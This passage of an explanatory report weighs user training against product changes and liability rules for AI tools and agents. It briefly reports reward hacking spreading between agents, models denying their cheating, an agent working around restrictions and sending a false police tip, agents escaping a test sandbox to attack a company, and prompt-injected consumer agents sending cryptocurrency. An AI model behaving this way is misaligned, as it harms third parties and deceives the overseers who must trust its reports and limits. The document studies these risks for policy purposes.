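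An agent's conduct also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% when the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs agents in teams therefore cannot assume that a low rate in Gray Swan's tests will hold. It could prevent more cheating by deleting rejected work from the agents' shared record than by telling an engineer to watch 256 agents more closely.

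Users also cannot reliably learn from the agent itself whether it tried to cheat. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A course for engineers should teach them to check the log and the changed files instead.

### Anthropic's response to unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

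This changed the system's surroundings but not the model or its users. An agent with no connection cannot send the police a false tip, even if no researcher is watching. Anthropic could have trained its researchers to supervise more closely, but they would have had to notice each workaround as it happened. The report's title also attributes the actions to the model, whereas Amazon attributed its outage to a user.

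Anthropic's remedy of isolating agents suits evaluations better than ordinary work. Researchers can test an agent on copies of websites, though this makes the tests less realistic, but a customer who wants an agent to update a live website has to connect the agent to it. Isolation can also fail. Faisal describes an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that relies on isolation therefore has to test whether the isolation works, as well as testing the agent.

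### A trial of security training

Companies trained staff in computer security long before they used AI agents, and one large trial measured the effect of such training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent employees ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. They randomly assigned employees to receive either a short lesson whenever they fell for an email or no lesson.

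The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average in the groups that received lessons. Among 19,500 people, that is about 330 fewer failures per email, but an attacker may need only one failure. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy. There was also no significant relationship between failure and how recently an employee had taken the annual security course, though that course was not randomly assigned. Unlike the trials of doctors trained to use AI, this one had an untrained group, so it could measure what the lessons added.

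The effect was small partly because three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues recommended technical measures instead, such as password managers that enter a password only on the correct site. Like a restricted role for an agent, these measures still work when the person has been fooled.

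The comparison with coding agents has limits. The trial covered one health care organisation, its lessons were brief, and the emails were meant to deceive. AWS engineers are specialists, and their employer can make them finish a course. Approving an agent's 150th request of the day is much like opening an email, since both are quick, routine and nearly always harmless, but setting an agent's permissions is a slower decision, and an engineer can ask a colleague about it. The trial is a reason to doubt that training will make people read approval requests carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether training can teach them to set permissions well.

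### Teaching people to delegate

Existing AI literacy courses mostly cover neither task. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, May 2026) argues that these courses teach people to judge an AI system's answers, on the assumption that the user sees the output, can reconsider before any harm occurs, and carries out the decision herself. All three assumptions can fail with an agent, because the user may never see most of its steps, it may send money or delete records before she can object, and she has delegated the action to it.

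Nama cites attacks on OpenClaw, a consumer agent that can work with a user's email and calendar. Attackers hid instructions in public social media posts, and agents that read the posts sent cryptocurrency without their owners' permission. The owners never saw an answer that they could have misjudged.

Nama therefore proposes that people learn to understand what authority they are giving an agent, to monitor and constrain it, and to work out who is responsible for harm. Nama also wants them to know that attackers can manipulate an agent through the material it reads, to recognise when an agent is acting instead of a person, and to trust agents neither too much nor too little. The argument is conceptual and Nama did not test it in a trial, so we don't know whether such training changes anyone's behaviour.

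Some of this would have been useful at AWS. An engineer trained to ask what authority she was granting might have checked the role before starting Kiro, found that it allowed the agent to delete a live environment, and created a narrower one. Such training could have a more lasting effect than a lesson on staying alert, because the narrower role still limits the agent after she has forgotten the course. But she needs permission to change the role and a product that shows her what it allows.

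Many users have neither. Nama complains that agents typically request access to email or financial accounts through a single "Allow" button, without explaining what they can do with that access or how to withdraw it, and that the agents' logs are meant for developers. Nama also writes that agents carry out irreversible actions first and report afterwards by default, which is too sweeping if Amazon's description of Kiro's default is right. The point about the button is stronger, because a course on delegation cannot help someone who can only choose between giving full access and giving none.

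Nama accepts that education alone cannot resolve these risks, and asks engineers to treat default settings as a way to teach users. For example, a permission screen could offer to let the agent read but not send email for one day, with deletion switched off. Users would learn what they were delegating as they delegated it, and even those who learned nothing would start with an agent that could not delete their files.

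## Choosing between training users and changing the product

A provider can restrict what a coding agent may delete, but only the customer knows which of its files matter. The main reason to give deployers duties of their own is that they often know things about a risk that the provider cannot easily find out. Economists and legal scholars were arguing about how to divide precautions between the maker and the user of a dangerous product long before employers bought AI systems.

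### Why deployers should carry part of the duty

The hospital, not the provider, sets its doctors' workload and decides whether they may use the note summariser for stroke patients. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that if liability moved entirely to manufacturers, professionals could shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". Nobody assumes that the manufacturer is to blame when a driver cannot operate a car.

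Who pays for harm also matters, because if the provider paid for all of it, the hospital would lose nothing when its doctors stopped checking. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent, and distinguished how carefully people act from how much they do. In its example of drivers and pedestrians, if drivers pay only when they are careless, they will drive carefully but too much, because they ignore the accidents that even careful drivers cause. If drivers pay for every accident unless the pedestrian was careless, they will drive the right amount, but pedestrians will walk too much. Both would choose correctly only if each bore the whole loss, and Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can achieve this.

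For an AI tool, the number of uses is the equivalent of distance. A hospital that never pays for the summariser's mistakes may run it on short files that a doctor could read in a minute, and a provider that never pays for them may advertise the tool for work it does badly. Under Shavell's analysis, the loss should fall on the side whose overuse does more damage. That could well be the hospital in the case of a summariser, but it is more likely to be the provider in the case of a chatbot with millions of users who cannot judge the risk.

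### The party best placed to decide

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that courts ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court would no longer judge whether a precaution was worth its cost. The party it identifies, the "cheapest cost avoider", bears the loss and decides what to spend on safety. If one party knows more about the risk and another can do more to reduce it, the court has to weigh the two advantages.

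Calabresi and Hirschoff think an employer may be a better decider than a careless worker, even if the worker was at fault. The employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can compare the machine with a safer one. This supports placing a training duty on the hospital rather than the individual doctor. But the same reasoning can also favor placing responsibility on the provider rather than the hospital, because the provider may receive error reports from every customer and can change the model.

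A warning does not settle whether the user or the manufacturer is better placed to decide what to do about a risk. Suppose a product causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Even a clear warning is of little use to her unless she has reason to think she is the one in a million and can buy something similar without the danger. The manufacturer can look for a safer product, or for a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sells such a test with the product and good substitutes exist, the user may become better placed to decide. A course on hallucination is like the warning alone, while a mark beside a doubtful drug is more like the test, because it shows the doctor when to check the file.

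Calabresi and Hirschoff also consider bystanders. A lawnmower's maker may have warned the owner not to mow near rocks, but a stone can still hit a passer-by who had no say. If the maker and the owner were both better placed than the passer-by to prevent this, she should generally be able to recover from either of them. The maker and the owner can then work out who pays. Calabresi and Hirschoff caution courts not to assume that a user is the better decider just because the manufacturer warned him. They apply the same caution to doctors whom drug companies have warned.

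Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea of the cheapest cost avoider to AI developers. She relies on a US Supreme Court case about a company that made turbines without asbestos, to which another company's asbestos parts were later added. The court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn workers, because it would often be better placed to warn them than the parts maker. Sharkey infers that an AI developer may be held responsible for what others do with its model if it had reason to expect that use.

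She also values liability for the information it produces, since a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to keep testing after launch. This weakens one argument for leaving the problem to deployers, which is that providers know little about their tools' errors in hospitals. A provider may know little about these errors because it has never had to pay for them.

Shavell's 1980 model leaves out the costs of liability itself. Hylton (2013) cites a later cost-benefit analysis by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, which found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a response by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who think the case is easy to make. Even in the 1980 model, liability is unnecessary if customers know exactly how risky each seller is. Diners who know which restaurants are likely to poison them will avoid them, so the owners clean their kitchens.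 If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, and all restaurants spend too little. Similarly, a hospital may know that summarisers invent drugs but not how often each product does so. Published error rates would let the hospital pay more for a better product.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI tool is used 1,000,000 times a year and makes a mistake in 1% of those uses, or 10,000 in all. Users catch 60% of the mistakes, so 4,000 get through. For €2 million, either the deployers could train their staff and raise the catch rate to 75%, or the provider could change the model and halve the number of mistakes.

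| Measure | Mistakes made | Share caught | Mistakes that get through | Cost per mistake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 60% | 4,000 | – |
| Training | 10,000 | 75% | 2,500 | €1,333 |
| Model fix | 5,000 | 60% | 2,000 | €1,000 |
| Training and model fix | 5,000 | 75% | 1,250 | €1,455 |
| Model fix, but users check less carefully | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | €1,333 |

Changing the product halves the mistakes that get through, while training cuts them by only three-eighths. To match the product change, training would have to raise the share of mistakes users catch to 80%.

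In the last row, users catch a smaller share of mistakes after the fix. They may relax once the tool is more reliable, or the fix may remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. If the catch rate drops to 50%, the fix is no better than training, and below 50% it is worse. A lower catch rate is also a reason to train users after the fix. If a course could still raise the rate from 50% to 75%, it would stop another 1,250 mistakes, compared with 750 if the rate had not dropped.

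Whether to pay for both training and the fix depends on how much harm each mistake does. At €1,500 each, the 4,000 mistakes cost €6 million a year. The cost of the measure plus the remaining harm comes to €5.75 million for training, €5 million for the fix and about €5.9 million for both, so the fix alone is the best choice. At €3,000 each, doing both comes to €7.75 million, slightly less than the €8 million for the fix alone.

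Now suppose that each mistake costs €1,500 and the deployers pay for both the harm and any training. The fix would cost the provider €2 million and save it nothing, so it has no direct financial reason to make the change. The deployers cannot change the model, but €2 million of training would save them €2.25 million in harm, so they buy the course. Together, the parties are €750,000 worse off than they would be with the fix, and 500 more mistakes get through.

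Calabresi and Hirschoff describe the same problem with smaller numbers. Someone who could prevent a $100 accident for $5 may do nothing if he knows the victim can prevent it for $50 and will bear the loss otherwise. The victim then spends $50, which is $45 more than necessary. A training duty can make this worse, because the provider can be more confident that someone else will take the precaution.

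If the harm falls on patients who cannot get compensation from anyone, deployers also have no financial reason to train users. A law requiring training would then prevent 1,500 mistakes, but the provider would still have no reason to change the product, which would be better.

The provider's best reply is that deployers can pay for the fix by buying the improved model as an upgrade. If 100 deployers use the tool equally, each could contribute €20,000 and avoid €30,000 in harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that bargaining would remove the waste if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, a deployer has to know that a fix is possible, check that the new version makes half as many mistakes, and be able to put pressure on the provider. A large hospital group might manage all this, but a four-person law firm probably won't.

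Making the provider pay for everything causes the opposite problem. The provider would make the fix, which costs €2 million and prevents €3 million in harm, but deployers would have little financial reason to keep checking. If their catch rate fell to 40%, 3,000 mistakes would get through, more than with training alone.

The example assumes that training and the fix cost the same and compares them over a single year. If staff turnover forces deployers to repeat the course every year, three years of training cost €6 million and stop 4,500 mistakes, while a fix that lasts three years costs €2 million and stops 6,000. But some errors are so hard to remove from a model that no provider could halve them for €2 million, or at all.

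### Blame for a system the operator barely controls

Training also affects whom people blame, which the example leaves out. The 737 MAX crews fit the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from car design. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that an operator who takes the blame for an accident protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room's design had hidden the facts the operators needed.

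Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the computer rejected the more extreme readings as invalid, so when he later rightly lowered the nose, the warning came back on. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The handover met that standard, so under those rules only the pilot could have failed.

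Elish argues that automation takes over most of the control while law and custom leave the responsibility with a person. After an accident, people focus on the last person who could have acted and overlook the earlier decisions of designers and managers. A training certificate can strengthen this effect because it makes the operator seem prepared for the failure.

But the operators in both cases did make serious mistakes, and the French investigators listed insufficient training among the causes of the crash. Better training might have saved the flight. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, and that she is writing about public blame, not legal liability. As a counterexample, she describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and people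 blamed the machine and its manufacturer.

The contrast suggests that operators are most exposed when they can tell something may be wrong but lack the information or authority to correct it. A doctor who knows only that some entries are false is in roughly that position.

### Oversight as permission to use a poor tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) makes a broader criticism of relying on people to catch errors. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He concludes that the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to use and move the blame from vendors and agency leaders to front-line staff.

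Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a list of warnings about the score and said that it must not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence. If it does, the defendant depends on the judge to notice when the score is wrong, and judges are not good at this.

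Green argues that vendors can also advertise a tool as better than human judgement and then blame human judgement when the tool fails. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, all three companies behind the face-matching system blamed the people who had used it. This was partly fair because the investigation was poor, but better detectives would not have made the software more accurate.

Green accepts that oversight can improve, and that how much is an open question. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of their tool's errors. His most general argument is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is persuasive for risk scores, because nobody can look up the right answer. It is much less persuasive for a list of medicines, because a doctor can compare the list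 with the patient's file even if the software wrote it faster than the doctor could.

Green proposes improving a tool that needs frequent correction, or no longer using it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. The public would then review this justification. Green also warns that good oversight can't justify a tool that violates people's rights, even if the tool is accurate, and training its users can't fix that problem.

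### The human as a liability shield

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, examines why companies put a person in the loop. Tschider uses a definition from a 2023 article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, in which a "human in the loop" is someone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. The person may be necessary for the system to work, may be there to reduce risk by stepping in when it malfunctions, or may serve as legal protection for the company that created the system.

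The legal protection comes from contract terms, such as liability caps and reimbursement clauses, and from the argument that the user's carelessness caused the harm. An injured person can then spend years arguing about the user's conduct while no one examines the product. In Tschider's words, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Tschider would change the law to shift liability from the people who supervise an AI system to those who design, test and manage it.

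A provider could fairly answer that its reasons for wanting a supervisor do not matter if the supervisor prevents harm. A doctor who stops a wrong prescription helps the patient even if the provider's lawyers suggested the check. But this argument depends on how well the doctor can actually catch errors, so that is what should be measured. If she has eight seconds per summary and no access to the file, her review gives the provider legal protection but does very little to make patients safer.

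Selbst identifies a different problem, which arises even when the user does everything right. Many AI tools look for patterns that people cannot see. If a hospital reasonably adopted such a tool, a doctor cannot be negligent for missing an error that no human could detect. A court that found her negligent would be imposing liability without fault. The tool may reduce total injuries, but the people it injures lose their claim for negligence.

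People can come to notice some AI errors. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they had sought help early and received emergency treatment. Researchers noticed because they had built the model so that people could inspect its reasoning. A doctor who was shown that link and accepted it might be negligent. If the model had instead linked pneumonia with skin cancer, she would not have known whether to believe it. Clinicians at Duke University's hospitals also developed a feel for a sepsis tool by using it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan is more optimistic than Selbst about negligence law and argues that courts should adapt it step by step to the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

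Selbst's argument applies much better to a prediction than to a drug the summariser made up, so training users is more useful for the summariser than for a tool whose answers nobody can check.

### The questions that decide a case

The arguments for and against deployers' duties depend on facts that differ between tools. Answering five questions establishes those facts.

1. **Was a safer design feasible at acceptable cost?** If it was, training should cover the time until the provider delivers it and the risk that remains afterwards. The 737 MAX already had a second sensor that its software could have used. The provider holds most of the evidence on feasibility, so it should have to produce it.

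2. **Can the user see the error in time?** A lawyer checking citations can. A recruiter who reads only the top-ranked applications cannot, and no course changes that.

3. **Does training measurably help?** A test with planted errors can show this if it includes an untrained group, as the phishing trial did. The gain should then be large enough to compare well with what a design change would achieve for the same money.

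4. **Does the user have the authority and time to act?** At 30 seconds per check, the invented tool's million uses need more than 8,300 hours of checking a year. A training budget does not pay for those hours. The user also needs permission to reject the output without having to justify every delay to a manager.

5. **Who pays for what remains?** Even with both measures, 1,250 mistakes a year get through in the example. If the provider pays for none of them, it has little reason to look for the next fix. If the deployer pays for none, it has little reason to keep its staff alert. However the two divide the cost, the injured person should not have to wait for them to agree.

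The first two questions matter most when the answer to both is no. If nobody can build a safer version and the user cannot see the errors, a course will not help much, and the deployer has to decide whether the tool's benefits justify the harm or to avoid using it for that task. If a safer version exists but the provider refuses to supply it, the deployer may do better to spend its training budget on switching to a competitor.
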